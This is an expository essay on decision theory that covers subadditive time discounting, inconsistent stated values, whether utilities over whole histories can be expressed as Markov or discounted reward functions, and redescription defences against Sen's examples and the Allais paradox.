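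The psychologist Daniel Read pointed out that the ten-year wait is also a longer interval than the one-month wait, and that this alone might explain the lower rate. If dividing a wait makes people discount more in total, short waits will have high rates wherever they fall. He tested this by measuring discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. As Frederick and colleagues report, the rate for the whole 24 months was lower than the compounded average rate for the three parts. The rates for the three parts were about equal, so people didn't become more patient about later periods. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) reports strong evidence of subadditive discounting in all three experiments.

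His participants chose between options, but *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, by Read and Roelofsma, also reports strong evidence of the effect with matching, where people name the amount that would make two options equally good.

Read's formula works much like the square root of payments. A wait of length d multiplies value by e^(−k·d^s), where k measures impatience and s lies between 0 and 1. If s = 1/2 and a wait of eight months reduces $100 to $80, a single wait of 24 months multiplies the exponent by √3 and reduces $100 to $68. Discounting the same 24 months as three separate eight-month waits multiplies the exponent by 3 and reduces $100 to $51.

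This is harder to fit into one utility than hyperbolic discounting is. A hyperbolic discounter may change her mind as time passes, but at any one moment she has a definite value for each amount at each date, and she can put them all in order. A subadditive discounter may have no such order. Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, describe an earlier study by Roelofsma and Read that offered people these payments in Dutch guilders:

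- 7 guilders in 1 week
- 8 guilders in 2 weeks
- 9 guilders in 4 weeks
- 10 guilders in 7 weeks

In the most common cycle, people chose the smaller, earlier payment from each neighbouring pair, preferring 7 guilders to 8, 8 to 9 and 9 to 10. But they also preferred 10 guilders in seven weeks to 7 guilders in one week. No assignment of numbers to the four payments can match all of these choices. A trader could get such a person to swap from 10 guilders down to 7 and back to 10, charging a small fee for each swap.

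A later survey, reported in Scholten and Read's *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, found a related pattern with larger amounts. Of the 196 participants, 60 percent chose $100 in 19 months over $118 in 22 months, but 62 percent chose $136 in 22 months over $100 in 16 months. The second choice doubles both the extra wait and the extra money. On the standard assumptions, someone who refuses to wait three months for $18 should also refuse when the same wait starts three months earlier, and so should refuse the two waits combined. About 28 percent of the participants refused the short wait and accepted the long one.

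Dividing a wait into parts doesn't always make it count for more. In one of their 2006 experiments, Scholten and Read had 53 students choose repeatedly between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one, both hypothetical, and adjusted one of the sums after each choice until the two seemed about equally good. For three consecutive waits of one week each, the 42 students whose results they analysed wanted an average of £542, £530 and £532 to match £500 at the start of the wait. Compounding these increases would turn £500 into about £611. For the same three weeks as a single wait, the students wanted £679, so the whole counted for more than its parts. Over 17 weeks the pattern reversed, and the students wanted only about 4 percent more per week, compared with about 8 percent for waits of three weeks.

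To explain both patterns, Scholten and Read drop the assumption that people value each payment on its own. In their later model, a person weighs the difference in money against the difference in time. Twenty-five pounds may look generous for waiting one more week, while a week is barely noticeable next to a gap of four months. The value of a payment then depends on what the person compares it with, and no utility function over dated payments can represent that dependence.

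### Stated prices for parts and wholes

Economists met the same problem when they asked the public to value environmental programmes. In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) asked residents of the Vancouver area what they would pay for improvements that included better rescue equipment and personnel. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, describes three groups. One group valued a long list of environmental services, from wildlife protection to waste disposal, then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of the disaster preparedness money should go to rescue. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued rescue alone.

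| Average value | Started with the whole list | Started with disaster preparedness | Rescue only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered about as much for rescue services alone as others did for the entire list, and the median values for the three starting points did not differ significantly. But people who started with the entire list valued the same rescue services at $14.

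A utility of holdings could in principle produce these numbers. If everything on the list except rescue equipment were worth $122, adding the equipment would raise the total by $14, even though it is worth $123 alone. It would be like a second umbrella, which is worth little to someone who already has one. But rescue equipment is no substitute for clean air, and it is hard to see why having one should make the other almost worthless. Bishop cites Carson and Mitchell's argument that economic theory doesn't necessarily rule out such gaps, but also cites other economists who find some of the gaps too large to believe.

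Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction, and that contributing to one good cause gives about as much of it as contributing to many. If so, a single utility could account for the figures, as long as the outcome included the satisfaction. But Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments and generally found evidence against both this explanation and the idea that people have a fixed budget for certain goods.

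The effect also appears with meals and stationery, which offer little moral satisfaction. Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) sold people vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal, using a procedure that gave them a reason to state their true values. The prices of the parts consistently added up to more than the price of the whole. Part of the difference could be due to diminishing value, since a main course leaves less room for dessert. Bishop also describes an experiment by Clark and Friesen (2008), in which people spent real money on orange juice, on the juice with some pens and correction tape, or on all of these with a disposable camera. The price of a smaller bundle depended on whether people had first priced a larger one that contained it. This inconsistency disappeared when the goods would go to charity instead, whereas one would expect the opposite if moral satisfaction were the cause.

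The effect of question order is harder to fit into a utility function than the effect of a full stomach. If a person would end up with the same juice and the same money, a utility function that depends only on what she owns gives the juice the same price, regardless of what she was asked beforehand.

### What the outcome has to include

A utility function can fully account for the diminishing value of umbrellas, or of desserts after a main course, as long as each outcome includes everything a person has.

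If someone prefers to receive money in smaller payments, a utility function can represent that preference only if each outcome is the list of payments. The sum of their square roots is then a valid utility function and is simple to calculate, but its domain is enormous. There are 2⁹⁹ ways to pay out $100 as a sequence of whole-dollar payments, and the function distinguishes between many of them even though the person ends up with $100 each time. This is sensible if she enjoys each win, but if she only wants the money, the change in √(total) describes her aims better.

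In the guilder example, describing each outcome by its amount and date isn't enough. The chooser prefers 9 guilders in four weeks to 10 in seven, but prefers 10 in seven weeks to 7 in one, so the outcome would also have to include the payment she turned down. If prices depend on earlier questions, the outcome would have to include those questions, and it is debatable whether wording of this kind may count as part of an outcome. The traveller's outcomes need no added detail, because the problem comes from her two beliefs about a late flight and not from her utility for $100.

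## Utilities over whole histories and what a reward signal can express

Someone may think that a world of happier people would be better than the present one, yet refuse to bring it about by killing everyone alive and replacing them. No utility function over end states alone can represent both attitudes.

A utility function over whole histories can express a valuation that depends on the situation. For example, it might assign 10 to a history in which the happier people were there from the start, 6 to one in which the present population lives on, and −100 to one in which the happier people replaced the present population.

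A utility function over whole histories can fit almost any behaviour, so some critics call it empty. It is also hard to use for a program that learns by trial and error, because the program needs feedback as it goes and the function gives only one number for the whole course of events. Whether rewards for single steps can replace such a function depends on how long the agent acts and how much of the past the rewards are allowed to reflect.

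### With a last step

Armstrong proves four theorems about this in *Utility versus Reward function*. Two of them assume that the agent knows it will take exactly n steps.

We can turn rewards into a utility by adding them up: U = R(h₁) + … + R(hₙ), where hᵢ is the history after step i. At any point, the expected value of U equals the rewards the agent has already received plus those it still expects. Since the agent can't change its past rewards, it chooses the same actions whether it maximises U or its future rewards.

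To turn a utility U into rewards, we choose any policy as a reference and let V(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows that policy from history h onwards. The reward for each step is the change in V, R(hᵢ) = V(hᵢ) − V(hᵢ₋₁). The rewards after step m add up to V(hₙ) − V(hₘ), because the terms in between cancel, as with a potential function. By step n the agent has no choices left, so V(hₙ) is the expected utility of the finished history, whatever the reference policy was. The agent can't change V(hₘ) after step m, so maximising future rewards is the same as maximising U.

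Suppose the agent has one opportunity to replace the population. If the reference policy is to leave people alone, expected utility starts at 6, so leaving them alone brings a reward of 0 and killing them brings −100 − 6 = −106. If the reference policy is to kill them, expected utility starts at −100, so leaving them alone brings 6 − (−100) = 106 and killing them brings 0. Leaving people alone is better by 106 in both cases.

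The method requires calculating the exact expected utility of every history. Armstrong notes that he has shown the equivalence only for agents that never make mistakes in these calculations.

### Without a last step

If the agent may go on forever, its rewards may add up to infinity, so Armstrong discounts them. The utility of an infinite history is then γR(h₁) + γ²R(h₂) + …, with γ between 0 and 1. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, this total is at most Mγ/(1 − γ). Every bounded reward function therefore has a matching bounded utility.

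In the other direction, each reward has to offset the discount: R(hᵢ) = [V(hᵢ) − V(hᵢ₋₁)]/γⁱ. When the discounted rewards are summed, the intermediate values still cancel, leaving the difference between a late V and an early one. But now the agent always has choices ahead of it, so the late V may always depend on the reference policy. Armstrong's theorem for this case therefore assumes that the influence of later actions on expected utility shrinks to zero.

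His counterexample is an agent with two actions, a and b. Its utility is 1 if it never chooses b, and 0 if it ever does. If the reference policy is "always choose b", following it leads to a utility of 0 whatever the agent has done so far, so V and every reward are always 0. An agent that maximises these rewards has no reason to avoid b, although choosing a forever would give it a utility of 1.

A different reference policy handles this case, but the rewards it gives are unbounded. With "always choose a", V is 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards, so the only nonzero reward is −1/γⁱ for choosing b for the first time at step i. After discounting, this reward is −1 at any step, as it should be. Before discounting, with γ = 0.9, the size of the penalty is about 194 at step 50 and 37,600 at step 100, and it keeps growing. Bounded rewards can't represent this utility, because they would give almost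 the same discounted total to two histories that differ only after a very late step, but a late b lowers this agent's utility as much as an early one.

Rewards may have to grow without limit even when Armstrong's assumption holds. His example is a utility that counts how often the agent chooses b, with less weight on later choices. If choosing b at step i adds 1/i², the utility never exceeds 1.65. The matching reward is 1/(i²γⁱ), which for γ = 0.9 is about 3.8 at step 100 and 35,000 at step 200.

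Some utilities can't be expressed as a discounted total of rewards, even if the rewards are unbounded. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent chooses b infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and that some reward function has this utility as its discounted total. The agent could choose b until the running total exceeds 2/3, which must happen because choosing b forever would bring the total to 1. It could then choose a until the total falls below 1/3, which must happen because choosing a forever would bring the total to 0. If it keeps alternating this way, it chooses b infinitely often, so the total should converge to 1. But the total keeps rising above 2/3 and falling below 1/3, so it can't converge.

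### Rewards for the current step alone

Armstrong's rewards can depend on everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that this is trivially true of any agent that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, provided that rewards may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step t after a history h is then the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t means h followed by t. Calculating this reward generally requires remembering the whole history, so the more interesting question is whether Markov rewards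 are enough.

A reward signal can only partly handle the case of the replaced population. Suppose each year in the happier world brings a reward of 10, each year in the present world brings 6, and killing and replacing everyone brings a one-time penalty of 100. After 25 years the extra reward equals the penalty, so an agent that doesn't discount and expects a longer future will kill and replace everyone. A larger penalty prevents this only if it exceeds all the extra reward the agent could gain afterwards. A utility function over whole histories can assign a low value to any history that includes the replacement, however long the new people live.

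In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a given length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Similarly, someone might want fish on one evening and meat on the next, in either order. Fish and meat bring rewards f₁ and m₁ on the first evening, and f₂ and m₂ on the second. The varied plans then bring f₁ + m₂ and m₁ + f₂, while the monotonous plans bring f₁ + f₂ and m₁ + m₂. Each pair adds up to f₁ + f₂ + m₁ + m₂, so the varied plans can't both be better than both monotonous ones. Discounting the second evening doesn't change this, because it multiplies f₂ and m₂ by the same factor.

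*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general rule. A set of policies is the full set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test, because if north and east are both permitted everywhere, so is turning from one to the other. Markov rewards also can't make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, since playing rock every time would be just as good.

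Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per condition, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the policies in a set became more varied. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or shows that none exists.

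Another, less worrying example of theirs is a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can enforce that, but Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the reward hypothesis, because the acceptable and unacceptable policies lead to exactly the same events.

### What the past may change

The diner is a problem for Markov rewards because what she eats on the first evening changes what she wants on the second. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) work out how much different kinds of reward allow earlier events to affect later preferences. They apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions to gambles over courses of events, then add increasingly strict conditions. Below, τ·L means the course of events τ followed by the gamble L, and ≿ means "is at least as good as".

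The weakest addition is memorylessness. The past must not change how the agent ranks the ways in which things could go on from its present state. In symbols, for any τ that ends in the state where L and M begin,

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M.

The student in the earlier example wants at least $9 for a mug she earned and at least $6 for one someone gave her. If the state records only that she has a mug, her preferences violate this condition. When someone offers her $7, she keeps the mug if she earned it but sells it if it was a gift, so whether she prefers keeping or selling depends on how she got it.

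For agents that satisfy memorylessness, the utility of a step t followed by τ is

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The formula follows from the fact that two utility functions for the same ranking of gambles can differ only in zero point and scale. Since the agent ranks what comes next in the same way with or without t, the step can only shift the zero point, by r(t), and stretch or shrink the scale, by m(t).

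For example, suppose a concert is worth 10 and a quiet evening is worth 0 to someone in town. Walking into town tires her, so the walk has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 1/2. The bus has a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 1. She prefers the concert either way, but it adds 5 if she walked and 10 if she took the bus.

Ordinary rewards, which simply add up, require a stronger condition called additivity. The past must not change even how much better one continuation is than another. For any τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state,

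p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

Each side of a comparison is a gamble, such as one that gives τ₁·L with probability p and N otherwise. Suppose L is the concert, M is the quiet evening, p is one half, and K is worth 7 more than N. After the walk, the concertgoer prefers the gamble with the quiet evening and K, because the concert is worth only 5 more than the quiet evening. After the bus ride, she prefers the gamble with the concert and N, because the concert is worth 10 more. Additivity rules out this reversal by making every multiplier 1.

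The mug owner, with +3 for getting a mug and −7 for giving one up, satisfies additivity. Her two prices need no memory, because the reward depends only on which of these things she is doing now. What she breaks is the strictest condition, path-obliviousness, under which only the final state matters. In symbols,

pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)K if and only if pL′ + (1 − p)N ≿ pM′ + (1 − p)K,

whenever L′ and M′ start from a different state but lead to the same final states as L and M, with the same probabilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess as a case where only the result counts, and gymnastics as one where the way of getting there counts too.

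| Condition added | Utility of a course of events | Valuations that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Any number for each one | Different prices for earned and given mugs, when the state doesn't record the difference |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | A tiring walk that halves the value of what follows |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | +3 for getting a mug and −7 for giving it up |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | One fixed value for having a mug |

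### How much the future counts

Designers usually discount rewards by the same factor at every step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which this doesn't work. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

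Suppose an agent on the middle path values jumping down at once at 80 and jumping one step later at 70, while an agent on the high path values going down as quickly as possible at 70 and waiting one step first at 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for each step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 along the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 along the high path. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path forever is worth −30. The high path should be better by 50, but with these numbers it comes out worse by 10 for any fixed discount factor below 1.

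Pitis solves this by letting the discount Γ(s, a) depend on the state and the action. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, waiting a step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever is worth 50, as required. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 give the correct values of 70 and 0.

He derives this form of utility from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and three others. These conditions apply to prospects (s, Π), in which the agent starts in state s and follows plan Π. He also assumes that the agent's ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or how it reached s.

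- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Plans that differ only in situations that never arise are equally good. If Π and Ω produce the same process from s, then (s, Π) ~ (s, Ω), where ~ means "is exactly as good as".
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks plans in the same way before and after taking the next action. If T(s, a) is the gamble over next states that action a produces, then (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω), where ≻ means "is better than".
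- **Horizon continuity.** What happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference. If ΠₙΩ means following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards, then U(s, ΠₙΩ) approaches U(s, Π) as n grows.

The discount can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Armstrong's agent that must never choose b violates horizon continuity. Choosing a for n steps and b afterwards has a utility of 0 however large n is, but choosing a forever has a utility of 1.

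A fixed discount is enough if only the best course of action matters. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives every optimal choice its correct utility. But that function may rank the other courses of action wrongly, as in the cliff example. This is a serious defect for agents that don't find the best course of action, including humans, as Pitis notes.

Bowling and colleagues need only one addition to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose A is better than B by some amount. After a step t, A must be better than B by γ(t) times that amount, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. In terms of utility, u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so they move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + γ(t), which turns each side into the expected utility of a gamble. The result is an axiom they call Temporal γ-Indifference:

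[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A.

If γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that when A and B are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them has t in front of it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind can represent them, with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The new axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number, and to additivity if γ(t) must be 1.

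The diner breaks the axiom, because a discount can shrink the difference between fish and meat but can't reverse it. Surprisingly, Armstrong's agent satisfies it. If a has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, and b has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, the total is 0 until the first b and −1 forever after. This avoids the problem of growing penalties because Bowling and colleagues compare policies over finite stretches of time, and prefer the one whose total is at least as high from some step onwards.

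They don't claim that people satisfy the five conditions. They answer the objection that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. The theorem therefore applies to the people with circular preferences among the guilder payments only if the circle was a mistake and not part of what they wanted.

### Absolute prohibitions

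Suppose someone thinks that no gain in happiness could justify any chance of killing everyone. No finite penalty for killing everyone is enough to represent her preferences. They violate continuity, because even a tiny probability of killing everyone makes a gamble unacceptable to her. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes the rewards that fit such preferences if the preferences are memoryless. Each reward is a list of numbers, and the agent compares totals as a dictionary orders words, using the second number only to break ties in the first. Here the first number would penalize killings and the second would measure happiness. The paper shows that the best policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties of those for ordinary rewards.

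Bowling and colleagues show that goals that put a limit on an average can break independence as well as continuity. Suppose a company wants to make as much money as possible while keeping its expected pollution below a cap. On its own, a profitable but dirty plan is worse than a clean one, because it exceeds the cap. If the company mixes each plan with a very clean third one, both mixtures may stay below the cap, and the mixture with the dirty plan is then better.

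### Adding memory to the state

Many of these failures disappear if the state includes the relevant part of the past. The diner's state only needs to record what she ate last, so that she can be rewarded for eating something else. Having an earned mug and having a given mug become separate states for the student, and a loss-averse person's state includes her reference point. If the state recorded that the people in the happier world had replaced others, every later year there could bring a lower reward, so the added happiness would never make up for the killing.

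Sometimes the state must include a running total. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, it ends with 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses whichever number it didn't receive, it always ends with 1. If the agent values a plan at its average total minus more than twice the variance, the second plan is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers what it received. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for such problems by adding a "stock" to the state, which carries the running total forward. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), this makes it possible to express goals such as keeping a total within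 a given range.

The cost is the number of states. Take ten objects, each of which a person either has or doesn't have.

| What the state records | Number of states |
| --- | --- |
| Possessions | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Possessions, and which of five origins each one has | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million |
| Possessions now, and earlier possessions as the reference point | 1,024² ≈ 1 million |
| Possessions now, and how likely the person thought she was to have each object, to the nearest tenth | 22¹⁰ ≈ 27 trillion |

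Recording the whole history is worse, because the number of histories grows exponentially with time. With two actions and two observations, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps. A program that learns from experience would hardly ever see the same history twice. This is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of specifying goals, several of which can express more than Markov rewards, and suggest that what a method can express has to be weighed against how easy it makes planning and learning.

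It therefore pays to remember as little as possible. Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of plans. He warns that there may still be uncountably many such states, even if the environment has only a few. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies the problem for agents with a fixed number of periods, who choose how much to consume in each. He merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

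- They end in the same physical state.
- Any given plan is exactly as good after one as after the other.
- They still meet these conditions after the same next step, whatever it is.

Haskell proves that, under his assumptions about preferences, this gives the smallest memory from which one can still work out the agent's utility step by step, meaning that any other such memory makes at least as many distinctions. If past consumption matters only because a person gets used to a certain standard of living, one number for that standard may replace the whole record. But for some preferences, the memory has to contain the entire history.

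By this test, the winners in the pen experiment would need a mark for "won" only for a while, since the extra value had disappeared after two hours. They would also need a clock to time when to drop the mark. Former owners of a mug value it more than people who never had one, so they need a mark too.

Under further conditions, Haskell can separate the memory into a part that affects beliefs and a part that affects tastes. When a mug owner raises her price, the record belongs with her beliefs if she did so because she learned that collectors want the mug, and with her tastes if she did so because she became attached to it.

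Even a complete record of the past wouldn't remove a conflict between what a person prefers now and what she chooses later, however. Haskell, like Pitis, assumes dynamic consistency, which means that earlier preferences and later choices agree. A participant who prefers €2.50 to the pen before the maths quiz, and the pen to €2.50 after it, violates this condition unless she had misjudged her own tastes.

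## Writing the situation into the description of the outcome

Adding the past to the state is one case of a more general strategy that philosophers call redescription. When someone's choices violate a condition of decision theory, a defender of the condition can reply that two different outcomes were described as if they were the same. Describing them separately removes the conflict. The earlier distinction between a mug that a student earned and a mug that someone gave her is an example. Defenders of redescription also use it to answer the best-known counterexamples to expected utility.

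### Cake and tea

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, begin with two examples from Amartya Sen. In one, a polite guest avoids taking the largest slice of cake. He takes y when offered slices x, y and z, listed from smallest to largest, but takes x when offered only x and y. In the other, an acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she prefers going (x) to staying at home (y), but she stays at home when the acquaintance then offers her a choice of tea or cocaine (z).

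Both people break the contraction condition, which Sen calls property α. It requires that anyone who picks an option from a menu also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The guest and the woman both pick y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}. A person with a fixed ranking who always takes the best available option would never do this, because removing z can't change how x compares with y. So no utility function over slices, or over ways to spend the afternoon, fits these choices.

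Redescription adds the rest of the menu to the description of each option. When there are two slices, the guest chooses between "x for me and y for the other person" and "y for me and x for the other person". When there are three, taking x leaves the other person y or z, so taking x is a different option. "Tea" similarly splits into "tea where tea is the only offer" and "tea where cocaine is also on offer". Each small menu now contains an option that is missing from the large one, so it is no longer part of the large menu and the contraction condition doesn't apply.

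The new labels make the choices permissible without explaining them. In the tea example, the woman's choice changes because she learns something. Suppose tea in an ordinary home is worth 10 to her, staying at home 5, tea in a home with cocaine 0, and taking cocaine −10. If she first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her acquaintance keeps cocaine, going is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she goes. After the offer she is certain, and going is worth 0, so she stays home. Her utility function stays the same and only her beliefs change. Baccelli and Mongin describe a theory by Bossert (2001) that builds on this idea by treating each option as the set of outcomes it might lead to.

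Removing the largest slice changes which slice it would be rude to take, but gives the guest no new information about the cake. A utility function can include rudeness as one extra feature. Suppose the slices weigh 100, 120 and 150 grams, and let the utility of each be its weight in grams, minus 60 if it is the largest on the plate. With all three on the plate, their utilities are 100, 120 and 90, so he takes the middle one. Without the 150-gram slice, the other two have utilities of 100 and 60, so he takes the smaller. The function also predicts that he would take the largest slice if it were more than 60 grams heavier than the next largest.

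Bossert and Suzumura (2009) instead treat politeness as a strict norm that rules out certain options on each menu, leaving the person to choose from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin welcome this as a proper theory, but complain that even a contraction condition rewritten to fit it holds only because it never applies, since the norm forbids y on the small menu. They would prefer a description under which the condition, given the guest's other choices, requires the choices he makes rather than merely being consistent with them.

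Baccelli and Mongin mention describing the options as "the largest slice", "the second-largest slice" and, if there are three, "the smallest slice". Every option on the small menu is then also on the large one. The guest takes the second-largest slice from the large menu, so the contraction condition requires him to take it from the small menu too, and he does. They write that the condition has nothing to apply to here either, but that is true only if "second-largest" means something different on each menu. But this description omits size, so the guest would have to value all second-largest slices equally, however small.

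### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a harder case in 1952. A person chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D, with prizes in millions of francs:

- **A:** 100 for certain
- **B:** a 10 percent chance of 500, an 89 percent chance of 100, and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- **C:** an 11 percent chance of 100, and otherwise nothing
- **D:** a 10 percent chance of 500, and otherwise nothing

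Allais thought that a very prudent person would choose A over B and D over C. According to Mongin's *The Allais paradox*, Allais meant this as an argument about what a rational person may do, and economists only later treated it as an experimental refutation of expected utility.

No utility function of money fits both choices. If A is better than B, then

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

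Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). If D is better than C, then

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) gives 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100), which is the exact opposite.

The choices break the independence axiom. Each gamble has an 11 percent part and an 89 percent part. In the 11 percent part, A and C pay 100, while B and D give a 10/11 chance of 500. In the 89 percent part, A and B both pay 100, and C and D both pay nothing. Under the axiom, the part that two gambles share should not affect which is better. Allais gave reasons why it might. Giving up a large, certain sum for even a small risk of nothing seems unwise. Also, the extra 1 percent chance of nothing is the only such chance in B, while in D it adds to an 89 percent chance of nothing that C also has.

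Philosophers who redescribe the outcomes usually imagine an urn with 100 numbered balls. This version tests Savage's sure-thing principle, a similar condition. If two gambles pay the same on some of the balls, changing that common payment must not change which gamble is better.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | Nothing, with regret | 100 |
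| C | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| D | 500 | Nothing, without regret | Nothing |

Someone who chose B and draws ball 11 gets nothing after giving up a certain 100 million francs. Someone who gets nothing from D had a 90 percent chance of that result and would probably have got nothing from C too. On this reasoning, getting nothing from B and getting nothing from D are different outcomes. Replacing A and B with C and D then changes more than the payment both options share on balls 12 to 100, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply.

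Suppose getting nothing without regret has utility 0, getting 100 million francs has 10 and getting 500 million has 13. D is then worth 1.3 and C is worth 1.1, so D is better, as Allais's choices require. A is worth 10, and B is worth 1.3 + 8.9 plus one hundredth of the utility of "nothing, with regret". A is better only if that utility is below −20. The new outcome therefore reconciles the choices only for a person so averse to regret that getting nothing with regret is more than twice as bad as getting 100 million francs is good.

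### Whether regret explains the choices

Baccelli and Mongin object that the table is incomplete. Someone who chooses A and then draws one of the first ten balls has missed out on 500 million francs, and would presumably regret that too. If outcome descriptions include regret, they should include it for every outcome where she might feel it, and her choice then depends on how these regrets weigh against each other.

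They also object that redescriptions take no account of economists' theories of regret, such as the minimax-regret rule. For each ball, regret is the difference in utility between the best payment available and the payment received. The rule selects the gamble with the smaller maximum regret. A's maximum regret is 13 − 10 = 3 and B's is 10 − 0 = 10, so the rule selects A. C's maximum regret is also 3 and D's is also 10, so the rule selects C, and Allais's pattern doesn't appear. On ball 11, C would have paid 100 million francs, just as A would have. The label "without regret" is therefore wrong, because the person who chose D has as much to regret as the person who chose B.

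More sophisticated theories that compare the gambles ball by ball give the same result. Loomes and Sugden's 1982 theory, in which a separate draw settles each gamble, is an exception. A person who gets nothing from D then has little reason for regret, because C would most likely have paid nothing on its own draw.

Disappointment fits the choices better, because it depends on how a payment compares with what the same gamble might have paid. Suppose a person loses one extra unit of utility for each unit an outcome falls below the gamble's average. B's average is 10.2. The outcome falls short by 0.2 with probability 0.89 and by 10.2 with probability 0.01, so B is worth 10.2 − 0.178 − 0.102 = 9.92, slightly less than A's 10. The same calculation gives 0.121 for C and 0.13 for D, so she chooses A and D, as Allais proposed.

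Baccelli and Mongin use Bell's 1988 disappointment theory to make this point. Their calculation compares only the worst outcomes, and that comparison would favour C over D, because getting nothing is less disappointing when the average was lower. Averaging, as above, gives the result they want.

They conclude that a developed theory can't both keep the sure-thing principle and reproduce Allais's choices. If regret is calculated separately for each ball, the theory keeps the principle but doesn't predict the choices. A theory based on disappointment does predict them, but it makes the value of a payment on one ball depend on the payments on the others, which violates the principle.

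The finding about disappointment was inevitable, because Allais's choices break the principle as long as outcomes are sums of money, and any theory that yields those choices must break it too. Defenders of redescription claim only that the principle holds for their new outcomes. If "nothing, when the average was 10.2" counts as an outcome, the disappointed person maximises the expected value of one utility function. The principle then has little or nothing to apply to, as with the cake. The finding about regret is more damaging, because it shows that a plausible label can fail to produce the choices it is supposed to explain.

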